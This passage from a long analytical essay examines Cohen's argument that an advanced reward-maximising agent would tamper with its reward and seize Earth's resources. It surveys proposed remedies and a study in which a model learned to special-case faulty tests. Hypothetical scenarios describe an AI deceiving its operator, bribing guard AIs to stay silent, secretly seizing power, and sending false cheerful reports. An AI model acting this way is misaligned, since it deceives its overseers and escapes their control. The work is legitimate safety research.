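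One of the podcast's hosts objects that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard. The failures show that those groups didn't find a way, but the assumption requires only that a way exists. This makes the assumption easier to defend but less informative. Similarly, every password-protected computer has a string of characters that unlocks it, and no theory rules out typing that string, but knowing this doesn't help anyone guess it. Cohen also needs to claim that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find a way if one exists, and he does so in the interview.

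### An agent shut in with its operator

The fifth assumption fails if an argument rules out interference. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) try to provide one in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They describe a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent's only action is to print text on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0.

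The agent cares only about rewards in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of those rewards. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it. An earlier version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), argues that such an agent would stick to its task even if it "saw clearly how" to hijack its reward.

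Myopia is essential because if the agent cared about what happened after the operator left, it could persuade the operator to carry out a plan outside, and the walls would make no difference. A myopic agent can still learn from all its past episodes while caring only about the present one.

The proximal model is a problem even in the sealed room. The three authors write that by the time the door opens, the rewards are "set in silicon, a famously mutable substrate". An agent that believes its reward is the number in a memory cell could try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell. As with the box, a history without tampering can't rule this model out.

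Cohen and colleagues respond by choosing the agent's prior. Their world-models are programs that have limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Each extra cell of memory used during an episode multiplies a model's prior by a factor β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, a model that needs ten extra cells has its prior divided by 10^20. Because the room is sealed, an accurate model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model that tracks how the agent's words might lead to tampering outside needs more memory.

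They prove that if the penalty is severe enough, the agent will very probably eventually settle on models in which the outside world can't affect its current rewards. The proof assumes that accurate models of the wrong kind need more memory than the true model. As preliminary evidence, they compared ten simple control tasks and found that bigger environments tended to need bigger neural networks, from a width of 8 for a pendulum to 1,600 for a walking robot. The relation is loose, though, since another walking task with the same number of dimensions needed only 400. The proof also establishes little about how the agent behaves before it settles, and no real computer could run the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

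The agent could still deceive or threaten the operator, since it earns reward for convincing answers rather than correct ones. If it threatened to cause harm outside, the operator could leave and take no action, and the threat would fail. The authors regard deception as tolerable because people could discover it and try again. For example, after learning from a faulty proposal, a team could use the next episode to ask the agent for the best argument against a new one.

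Sealing the room removes most of the magic box's appeal. The agent's advice can't improve the outside world until the episode is over, so the number on a box in the room would hardly change because of anything the agent did during the episode. The operator has to judge the advice instead, and people outside benefit only from what the operator has understood. Cohen thinks that engineers could probably build a secure enclosure, but that few developers would do so unless a law required it.

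### Assumption 6: the better player wins

The final assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game if winning is possible. The game here is a contest for resources. The agent wants energy to protect its reward, and people want energy for other things, such as growing food.

The assumption is close to true by definition, because Cohen doesn't count an agent as "sufficiently advanced" if it would lose to humanity. It is less clear whether anyone will ever build an agent that wouldn't lose. Cohen thinks it would be extremely surprising if this proved too hard, although it could take another 80 years.

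People might get help against the dangerous agent by setting other AIs to guard it. Cohen replies that guards advanced enough to matter would also interfere with their own rewards if they could. The dangerous agent could offer to create a helper that would take over the world and give every guard the maximum reward forever, as long as the guards kept quiet. Two equally advanced agents would have even more reason to cooperate, since a single system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards.

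One of the hosts suggests giving two agents opposite goals, so that each tries to thwart the other. Cohen compares this to having two people shoot basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide above it every time. If either player slips up once, the other scores. His reply about bribed guards has a gap because it assumes the guards satisfy the first four assumptions. A myopic guard, or one that merely imitates a careful human, would not care about getting maximum reward for ever.

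### From guarding the camera to catastrophe

An agent that has run the test and believes the proximal model wants its camera to record a 1 at every future step. Putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera achieves this only until somebody notices. Any small act of tampering could lead people to switch the agent off, so it must first gain enough power to prevent that.

After that, the agent would still have something to gain. Suppose the chance that something destroys the camera within a million steps is one in a million, and that the agent would lose all 1,000,000 units if this happened. The expected loss is 1 unit. Defences that cut the risk to one in ten million would reduce the expected loss by 0.9 units, and the agent's goal includes no penalty for the energy they use. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the dangers. They argue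 that more energy could always reduce these risks a little further, so people would have to compete with the agent for all the energy on Earth and would lose, leaving none for human survival.

One of the podcast's hosts finds it odd that an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets would not edit its own memory, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that even an agent whose reward depended on a memory cell would need to both edit the cell and take over. Suppose the agent takes one step a minute, sets the cell to 1, and is shut down by people a day later. It has earned 1,440 units of reward, while honest work at 0.7 a step would have earned 700,000 over a million steps. Editing the memory earns more reward only if the agent can also prevent people from changing it back.

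The answer applies to agents that look far ahead and can predict how people will react. A less capable or more short-sighted agent might well edit its memory and get caught. The host wonders whether such agents could also do catastrophic damage, but Cohen doubts it because people would shut them down.

Another objection came from a reader of Cohen's essay, who could see how the six assumptions lead an agent to interfere with its reward, but not how they lead to catastrophe without further premises. At least two more seem necessary. The agent's goal must include nothing that restrains it, such as a penalty for using energy, and the agent must look far enough ahead for tiny reductions in risk to matter.

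The prediction also requires that fighting people for their last resources be safer for the agent than leaving them alone. If the fight carried a one in 100,000 risk of losing everything, the agent would lose 10 units in expectation and gain only 1 by removing all the remaining risk to the camera, so it should leave people alone. The sixth assumption makes the agent likely to win, which may be enough to justify seizing the camera but not this last step. Cohen would presumably answer that an agent controlling the world's infrastructure would face almost no risk from people, but that is a claim about the size of its advantage as well as about who would win.

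### Cohen's estimate of the danger

In 2022, Cohen assigned numbers to these assumptions in an essay for a prize competition. He made the numbers optimistic so that they would be hard to dismiss as alarmism, and he warned readers not to treat them as his real opinions.

The percentages refer to a future Cohen imagined, in which at least ten people or organisations run dangerously advanced agents without trying to avoid the six assumptions. Each percentage is the probability that an assumption would fail for at least a certain share of those agents, not the probability that the assumption is false.

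| Assumption | Fails for at least this share of the agents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Rational weighing of information | 40% / 80% / 90% | 40% / 10% / 5% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal model | 35% / 75% / 90% | 25% / 10% / 3% |
| 4. Cheap tests | 30% / 70% / 90% | 30% / 10% / 3% |
| 5. Control is possible | 10% | 15% |
| 6. The better player wins | 1% | 5% |

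In the second row, for example, Cohen gives a 40 per cent chance that at least 40 per cent of the agents fail to weigh information rationally, but only a 5 per cent chance that at least 90 per cent of them do. Humanity would be safe by luck only if every agent violated at least one assumption, and he puts the chance of that at 10 per cent.

He added this to the other ways in which humanity might survive:

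| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group or a small alliance stops everyone else, using weapons, spyware or weaker AI | 15% |
| Such a group does so with a very advanced AI that avoids an assumption | 13% |
| Fewer than ten people or organisations ever run such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Every carelessly run agent violates an assumption anyway | 10% |
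| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least 39 per cent for catastrophe. Cohen calls this a minimum because each figure is optimistic and because he added them as though no two routes could overlap. He assumes that developers deploy human-level AI by 2070, but sets no deadline for the catastrophe. He also leaves out any other way AI might cause one.

The result is one researcher's judgement from 2022, and it depends more on his estimates about politics than on those about the magic box. Human institutions account for 48 of the 61 points. If Cohen had given governments a 40 per cent chance of enforcing a ban instead of 20 per cent, the figure for catastrophe would have fallen to 19 per cent. If he had been certain that some carelessly run agent would satisfy all six assumptions, the figure would have risen only to 49 per cent.

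## An agent that aims at the world instead of the display

Cohen's prediction depends on the agent giving up the distal model. Designers who wanted the agent to keep aiming at the number on the box couldn't just make it believe that model, because the model is false and the agent could discover this by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera. They could instead change the agent's goal from maximising the number it receives to maximising the number on the box. The agent would then have no reason to hold up a sheet marked 1.00, even if it knew that doing so would raise the number it receives.

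### Scoring the inferred state

Hibbard proposed agents of this kind as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then uses the model to score the state of the world, so its observations matter only as evidence. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. A film on television doesn't change such judgements, because he knows it is make-believe.

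Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, and z a state the world might be in. If the goal is the good of the universe, the score is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) × G(z)

The sum runs over all the possible states. Suppose the agent gives a 70 per cent probability to water still reaching the fields, which would make the world worth 0.60, and a 30 per cent probability to the canals having silted up, which would make it worth 0.50. The score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.57. Covering the camera with a sheet marked 1.00 would give a reward-maximiser 1.00, but Hibbard's agent would still score 0.57 because it accounts for having put the sheet there itself.

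Covering the camera can also hurt this agent, because the agent loses information. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can watch a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it replaces its observations with fake ones, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves its observations alone.

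Hibbard also proves that the agent won't rewrite its own goal, as long as nothing outside it can read or alter its program and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every possible change by its present goal. But he supports his argument that the agent won't delude itself with two small examples, not a general proof. He notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the right model would gain nothing from further observation.

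The formula assumes that the agent can calculate G(z) for any state it imagines, but the box only reports the value of the world's actual state. The designers would therefore have to write G into the agent, and if they could do that, they would not need the box.

Within the thought experiment, the designers could have the agent score each state by the number the box would display in it. Since the display always equals the true value, nobody would have to write down G, and the agent could learn from experience what raises the number. But this works only because the box is magic. An agent that aimed for a high reading on an ordinary thermometer would hold a lighter under it, so with ordinary instruments the designers would have to write G themselves.

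### Tampering with a function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can corrupt its reward. The first is to tamper with the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or with the feedback people use to correct it. The second is to leave the function alone and give it false input. In the magic box example, the recognition software serves as the reward function. Rewriting the software to return 1.00 for every image is function tampering, and holding up a sheet of paper is input tampering.

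They illustrate function tampering with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function starts out wrong, paying +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits its user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also change them itself by standing on certain squares. What it does depends on what it maximises:

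| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it receives | Sets both numbers to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| The present function, allowing for how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| The present function, planning as if it would guide all later actions | Leaves the numbers alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
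| The function the user intends, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then gathers diamonds |
| The function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

The second and third agents both judge imagined futures by their current reward functions, so neither gains by installing one that gives higher rewards. The second foresees that a corrected function would lead it to stop gathering rocks, so it resists correction. The third ignores this effect and has no reason to seek or prevent correction.

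The fourth agent treats the right function as an unknown fact, so corrupting the user's corrections would only mislead it. But it never observes the right function directly, so its designers must tell it how people's corrections relate to what they want. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The fifth agent can learn how corrections come about, but it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

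Input tampering needs a separate remedy. In a second grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. One option is to give the reward function the agent's entire history of actions and observations. The function could then reward only one successful sequence, which in this grid is stepping up, stepping right and stopping. Anyone who could write such a function could more easily program those steps directly. A practical version would have to recognise success however the agent achieved it.

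Hibbard's remedy, the other one, is a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens doesn't believe that the picture is a diamond. But the function must interpret those beliefs correctly. Two agents may both be 90 per cent sure that the world is in state 1 and not state 2, while one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first agent would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second.

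Designers can combine the remedies, and Everitt and colleagues show that, under stated assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This would fail if, for instance, the agent could change its function to persuade others that it would cooperate. They leave open how to specify a good reward function. For an agent meant to improve the universe, that function is G, whether designers write it directly or write the rules for learning it from people.

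### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

An agent can also have a reward that it doesn't receive as an input. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but she still wants it. Similarly, the reward of Kosoy's agent depends on the state of the world, and the agent can estimate it by running an experiment, which may take a lot of resources.

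An agent cannot learn some rewards of this kind. If two states have different rewards but look the same under every possible experiment, the agent can never find out which one it is in. Alice would have this problem if she cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affected nothing she could observe. Kosoy therefore defines a state by what the agent would observe after each course of action. This definition excludes any G under which keeping a promise matters in itself, because no later experiment could distinguish a real promise from a perfect false memory of one.

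Kosoy proves that for any reward defined on such states that meets certain mathematical conditions, there is an experiment whose result equals, on average, the reward of the state in which it began. In one example, an agent wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. It can use levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips, but opening a shutter to look makes the machinery jerk and ruin the metal. The agent should look occasionally while it learns but mostly keep the shutter closed, whereas an agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would have no reason to keep it closed.

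The designers of a magic box agent would have to choose the experiment. Suppose they define the reward as the number the camera would read if the agent looked now. A sheet marked 1.00 then makes the reward 1.00, so the agent again gains by tampering. If they add that the agent must first clear away any paper, it could replace the box with a replica. They need an experiment whose average result equals the true value in every state the agent can bring about, and they would need to know G to check that they had found one.

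Kosoy's definition also has a problem when the agent might be destroyed. A bodyguard robot may need to block a bullet with its own body, which is worthwhile only if the person then escapes. The robot can't run any experiments after its destruction, so the definition treats all futures without it as the same state, with the same reward. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser could supply the missing judgement, but leaves the mathematics for later work.

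### Finding the goal in a learned model

Even a correct definition of G would be useless to an agent that couldn't connect it to its model of the world. Because the agent has to learn that model, its designers must state the goal before they know what the model will contain. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions to match against the model it learns. For the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", these might include an address, photographs and recordings. A description may fit nothing in the model, or several things, and the best match may change as the agent learns more. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and expects designers of real-world agents to know enough to write good descriptions.

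Goodness is much harder to describe than John Smith. Suppose the designers define G by the number of good lives. The agent's model might represent the world as cells, atoms or unlabelled numbers in a neural network, with nothing that corresponds neatly to a life.

The match can also fail after working for years. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it can't tell what its goal now requires.

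De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one, choosing the translation that best preserves what each action does and what the agent sees. He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The best translation in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal therefore remained the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

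A reward signal avoids this difficulty because the agent keeps receiving a number however its picture of the world changes. Much of the magic box's appeal is that it locates goodness in the world so that the agent doesn't have to. But De Blanc finds reward unsatisfactory because it only stands in for the changes we care about and comes from a system the agent may manipulate. Aiming at the display gives the agent an easier target to find in its model, but it must still pick out the right box, and a description such as "the white box with lit digits" also fits a replica.

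### Would such an agent do good?

Suppose designers solve these problems and build an agent that reliably aims at the true value. Cohen says on Hear This Idea that maximising how good the world is would be "by definition, good behavior", though it might involve seeking power to make sure everything goes well.

The definition determines the agent's goal, but what the agent achieves also depends on what it knows. Suppose it believes that pumping groundwater has a 90 per cent chance of raising the value of the world from 0.60 to 0.70, and a 10 per cent chance of ruining the soil and lowering it to 0.20. The expected value is 0.65, so the agent starts pumping. If the chance of ruin was 50 per cent given everything soil scientists know, the expected value was 0.45 and pumping was a mistake. The box correctly shows 0.20 once the soil is ruined, but it doesn't show the risk beforehand.

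One of the podcast's hosts observes that trial and error could do a lot of harm in the real world, but that the problem might disappear in a simulation. But somebody has to write the simulation, and if they left out the weakness of the soil, the agent would learn to pump.

### The danger of trying everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can reach any state from any other, and so can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

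"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that an asymptotically optimal agent will almost certainly either be destroyed or become incapacitated. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any computable environment, its performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it then is. It is incapacitated if it no longer has any real opportunity to bring about its own destruction, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing most of its abilities. The proof assumes that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever.

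Suppose the agent has opened a certain valve a hundred times without benefit. There is a computable world, identical to the real one so far, in which opening the valve once more brings a reward of 1 for ever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable world must therefore eventually try the valve again. The same reasoning applies after that attempt, and to every other course of action that remains available. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, after 100 attempts, and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

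The theorem applies to any event that would show up in the agent's history, not just its own destruction. If the event is the ruin of a region's only water supply, it must either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. The agent could still count as optimal afterwards, because the standard compares its performance only with what is possible from its present position. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He knew better than to try, but it bothered him that he would never know what he might be missing.

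An agent that maximises expected value needn't explore this much. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the step never comes. The agent gives each step's reward 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. At the start, there is a 25 per cent chance that the risky action already gives 1. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

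An agent that aims at the true value can therefore be cautious, but its caution is only as reliable as its beliefs. If it has the wrong beliefs about soil, it pumps the groundwater even though it explores no more than expected value justifies.

*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes a remedy, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee has the same two guarantees as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. The mentor needn't be an expert, but must be someone we trust not to cause the harm we want to avoid. A human mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even without recognising the danger. In a blog post about the paper, Cohen advises against having the agent explore at all, and recommends that a person or another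 trusted party do it instead.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how much help an agent needs. It scores each round by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies the scores together, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. The paper shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same measure of success for an agent that never observes its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers.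 These results suggest that an agent with the box would still need people who know what to avoid, even though the box measures value perfectly.

### Power for good ends

An agent that aims at the good of the world has reasons to seek power, since people may block the canals, start a war or switch the agent off, and more power would help it prevent this. Hibbard expects that his agents might also try to increase their ability to observe the world, since they score better when they can estimate its state accurately. If G depends on how people's lives are going, that could mean a great deal of surveillance. An agent that is still learning what people want has a similar motive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate its user, and it might do so before it had learned how much the user minds.

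An agent that guards its camera can use all the energy on Earth for defences because its goal gives no weight to what people lose. But if an agent that aims at G takes the energy people need to grow food, the true value falls, and so does its score. So Cohen's argument that people would be left with nothing doesn't apply to an agent that aims at G.

An agent that aims at the world may still take control away from people. Suppose the world would be worth 0.70 under shared control and 0.80 if the agent ran everything, before counting people's loss of control over their own affairs. If that loss lowers G by 0.05, the agent takes over, because 0.75 is more than 0.70. If it lowers G by 0.15, the agent leaves control shared.

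One might object that a takeover at 0.05 would be bad because people's control is worth more than 0.05. But then the function was not the true G, which the thought experiment rules out, so Cohen's "by definition" answers this objection. It does not answer the objection that nobody may rule people without their consent, even to make the world better. That is a limit on how to pursue the good, and no number for the goodness of the world can express such a limit.

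Because the agent can be wrong, it has a reason to leave people in control, though not always a sufficient one. Suppose a plan would raise the true value by 0.10 if it works and lower it by 0.40 if it fails, and the agent thinks the plan has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Acting alone has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.05. If people would always block the plan when it was going to fail and never otherwise, letting them decide has an expected gain of 0.09, so the agent should defer. If they would also block it half the time when it was going to work, the expected gain from deferring falls to 0.045, and the agent does better by overriding them. An agent that is too confident in its plans will override people more often than it should, even though it aims at exactly the right thing.

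### One person's satisfaction

Cohen's claim also depends on the box being the evaluator. He also considers a person who types into a computer how satisfied they are. An agent that holds the distal model would try to satisfy that person, but Cohen points out that the person might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world to keep them satisfied. Seizing power, which would have counted as a success with the box, might therefore count as a failure.

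| What the agent does | True value of the world | The person's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Takes power openly and governs well | Rises, if G gives little weight to people's control | Falls, if the person objects |
| Takes power secretly and governs well | Rises, on the same condition | Rises, until the person finds out |
| Neglects the world and sends the person cheerful reports | Falls | Rises, if the person believes them |

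In the third row, the agent hasn't touched the computer or the number the person enters. The person really is satisfied, so the agent has achieved its goal even on the distal model. With the box, false reports would gain the agent nothing, because the display would fall with the true value. The person's disapproval can restrain the agent only if the person knows what it is doing and objects, and the agent has a reason to keep the person from knowing or from objecting.

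## What trained agents learn from a reward number

Cohen describes the agent in front of the box as one that maximises reward. Developers of today's AI systems can't give a system a goal so directly. They train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights, and use the reward to adjust the weights. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on the box's number would try to maximise that number.

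### Reward as a chisel

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a trained agent's dispositions without becoming its goal. Turner, who developed the idea with Quintin Pope, compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the network.

A simple training method called REINFORCE shows what this means. After the network takes an action a in a situation s, the method changes the weights θ by

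Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here r is the reward, b is a running average of recent rewards, and α sets the step size. The network gives the action the probability π(a | s), and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable. An action therefore becomes more likely if it brings more reward than usual and less likely if it brings less. Because the reward only scales the adjustment, a network can improve under this rule without predicting or representing its reward.

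Suppose the average reward is 0.50 and the network digs a canal, which brings a reward of 0.60. The training rule strengthens digging in proportion to the difference, 0.10. Holding up a sheet of paper marked 1.00 would give a difference of 0.50, five times as large, but only if the network tried it. If the chance of trying it is one in a billion at each step, and training lasts a million steps, the network has about a one in 1,000 chance of ever trying it. If it never does, the reward for holding up paper has no effect on training. The network is then shaped only by the rewards for things it did, such as digging canals and bringing in harvests.

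Turner describes an AI that is rewarded through a button when it puts rubbish away. Training strengthens whatever computations led it to tidy up. Turner argues that by the time the AI is clever enough to understand the button, it already cares about other things and won't necessarily want to press it.

One critic objected that real rewards contain mistakes. If people sometimes reward a messy room that looks tidy, training favours an AI that aims at the reward over one that aims at tidiness, even if neither ever touches the button. This objection doesn't apply to the magic box as long as nothing interrupts the channel, because the reward always matches the true value, and that makes Turner's position easier to defend.

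Another critic thought the training method matters, because an agent that learns to predict reward and plans with its predictions should behave much more like a maximiser than one whose rewards directly adjust its habits. The critic imagined a grid with an easy task near the agent's starting point and, far away, a set of buttons that actually determine the reward. A habit-forming agent would probably learn the task and never learn to use the buttons, if pressing them at random usually reduced its reward. An agent built to explore and solve hard problems would probably find them. Turner replied that these predictions sounded somewhat like his own, but maintained that his argument also covers agents that learn to predict reward.

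### The monk who declines narcotics

A reader of Cohen's 2022 essay illustrated Turner's objection with a monk. The monk can work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because taking them would redirect the monk's goals towards getting more. An agent could likewise realise that holding up a sheet marked 1.00 would raise its reward, foresee that training would then strengthen the habit, and leave the sheet alone because it cares about the farms. Such an agent is as good at forming hypotheses as Cohen assumes, but it doesn't choose its actions by the reward it predicts.

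Cohen's reply relies on the agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games and has to find out during play what earns reward. When he raised this example with his critics on Twitter, they answered that the agent could start, as people do, with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revise them. Cohen responded that if reward is the measure of success, "find out what causes success and do it" describes the same behaviour as "find out what causes reward and do it". He argued that an agent that had learned this strategy for new games would also try it elsewhere, and would find in training that it works there too.

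The reply shows that the agent must use reward as evidence, but it is less clear what the reward is evidence of. Someone learning an arcade game watches the score to find out what the player is supposed to do, but few people would think they had won if they opened the cabinet and rewired the counter. Cohen answers that this shows only that an agent will consider the distal model, on which its reward depends on the number on the box. His critics' argument requires the agent to consider no other model, and an agent that holds up a sheet of paper will find that the distal model predicts the wrong reward. But this answer doesn't deal with the monk's case, because the monk's prediction about narcotics is correct. The two sides disagree about whether an agent that pursues reward in unfamiliar games will pursue it everywhere, or only when it has no better guide to what it should be doing.

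Turner's side also counts it as evidence that reward needn't become a goal that most people don't spend their lives maximising pleasurable brain chemistry. Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many feel attracted to others before any romantic experience could have rewarded them for it, so he argues that at least some human desires must be innate. He suspects that instinct also blocks some easy routes to pleasure, such as chewing food and spitting it out when already full. The reader who gave the monk example thought Cohen had misread Turner and Pope, whose account of the brain includes built-in reward circuits and learning by prediction as well as learning from reward.

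Cohen's explanation may also apply to chatbots, which would weaken his argument. A chatbot isn't a pure reinforcement learner either, since it first learns to predict human text. If goals from another source keep people from chasing brain chemistry, goals learned from text might keep a chatbot from chasing reward.

A host of Hear This Idea raises a similar case. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow, crude trainer that can test a disposition only in people who actually live. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have produced people who make full use of them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a situation that has never occurred, test how the agent behaves in it, and correct the agent in advance. It could reward the agent thousands of times for covering an imaginary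 camera before anyone brought paper into the room, which would invalidate the one-in-1,000 calculation above. It would do so only if its model predicted that covering the camera increases reward.

Pope comes close to Cohen on one practical point when he remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. Cohen says that an agent's deeper reasons don't matter for his argument. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. Cohen's reasoning works for an agent that pursues reward for some further reason, but Pope's agent doesn't pursue reward at all. Once it had secured the button, it would have no use for a camera that reads 1 for ever and would turn to its other aims, which might be better or worse for people than an endless effort to protect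 a camera.

### The star on the right

A trained agent can also pursue the wrong goal without seeking reward. The same podcast host describes a video game that rewards the player for reaching a star, which is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. "Go to the star" and "go right" earn the same reward in every level. If the designers then put the star on the left, an agent that has learned to go right will skilfully go the wrong way. Researchers call this misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run right through the level instead.

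The reward in the game was correct every time, so correcting it would not have helped. The same mistake could happen with the magic box. Suppose canals raised the true value in every region where the agent trained, and the agent learned to dig canals. Its developers then send it to a valley that floods, where canals lower the box's reading from 0.60 to 0.40. The agent keeps digging if the developers have ended its training and disconnected the reward. If it still receives rewards and learns from them, the lower reading discourages it from digging more canals.

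Cohen regards misgeneralisation as a failure to form and test hypotheses. An agent that finds the star on the left should try whichever goal seems more plausible and change its behaviour at once if the reward doesn't come. He admits that this may have been impossible in some of the experiments, because the agent no longer saw its reward. He expects agents that become certain too early to be less capable, which would limit how dangerous they could be.

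This cure has a side effect that the box's designers would not want. An agent that keeps investigating what its reward depends on will stop digging in the valley, but it may also eventually try covering the camera with the sheet of paper. An agent convinced that reward comes from canals has no reason to try this, although its digging will do harm in the valley.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

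In the star example, training supported the right goal and the wrong one equally well. In August 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, with Turner as a mentor, found that training on correct behaviour can make a model behave worse even on the same kind of task.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems and tests that its code was supposed to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For instance, one required a function that finds the smallest of three numbers to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0. An honest solution fails this test, but code can pass it dishonestly by treating that input as a special case.

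The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only the honest solutions. A language model identified these, and the researchers checked the results by hand, removing two or three cheats it had missed. They then trained the model on the remaining 146 examples without the instruction to cheat.

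The retrained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, cheating fell, as expected from training on honest solutions. The increase probably came from the reasoning before each answer. Half of the honest examples mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. The model apparently learned to think about passing the tests, which sometimes led it to cheat.

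Among other models trained on the same examples, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, leaving out the instruction produced more cheating than keeping it in.

The box scores the state of the world, so it would give the same reading for a canal dug to help farmers and for an identical canal dug after the agent had considered covering the camera and decided against it. If training strengthens the reasoning along with the action, a perfect score for outcomes doesn't fully control what the agent learns.

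But the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini by distillation, which means imitating chosen examples, rather than by giving it a reward. The result therefore can't show that maximising a perfect reward would have the same effect. They also began by asking for cheating, and they don't believe that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. They didn't test training the model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was the cause.

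### Models that grade themselves

A trained agent can learn to interfere with its reward when interference is easy. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin with a proof that it would then be the best policy. (*Wireheading* is another word for tampering with one's own reward.)

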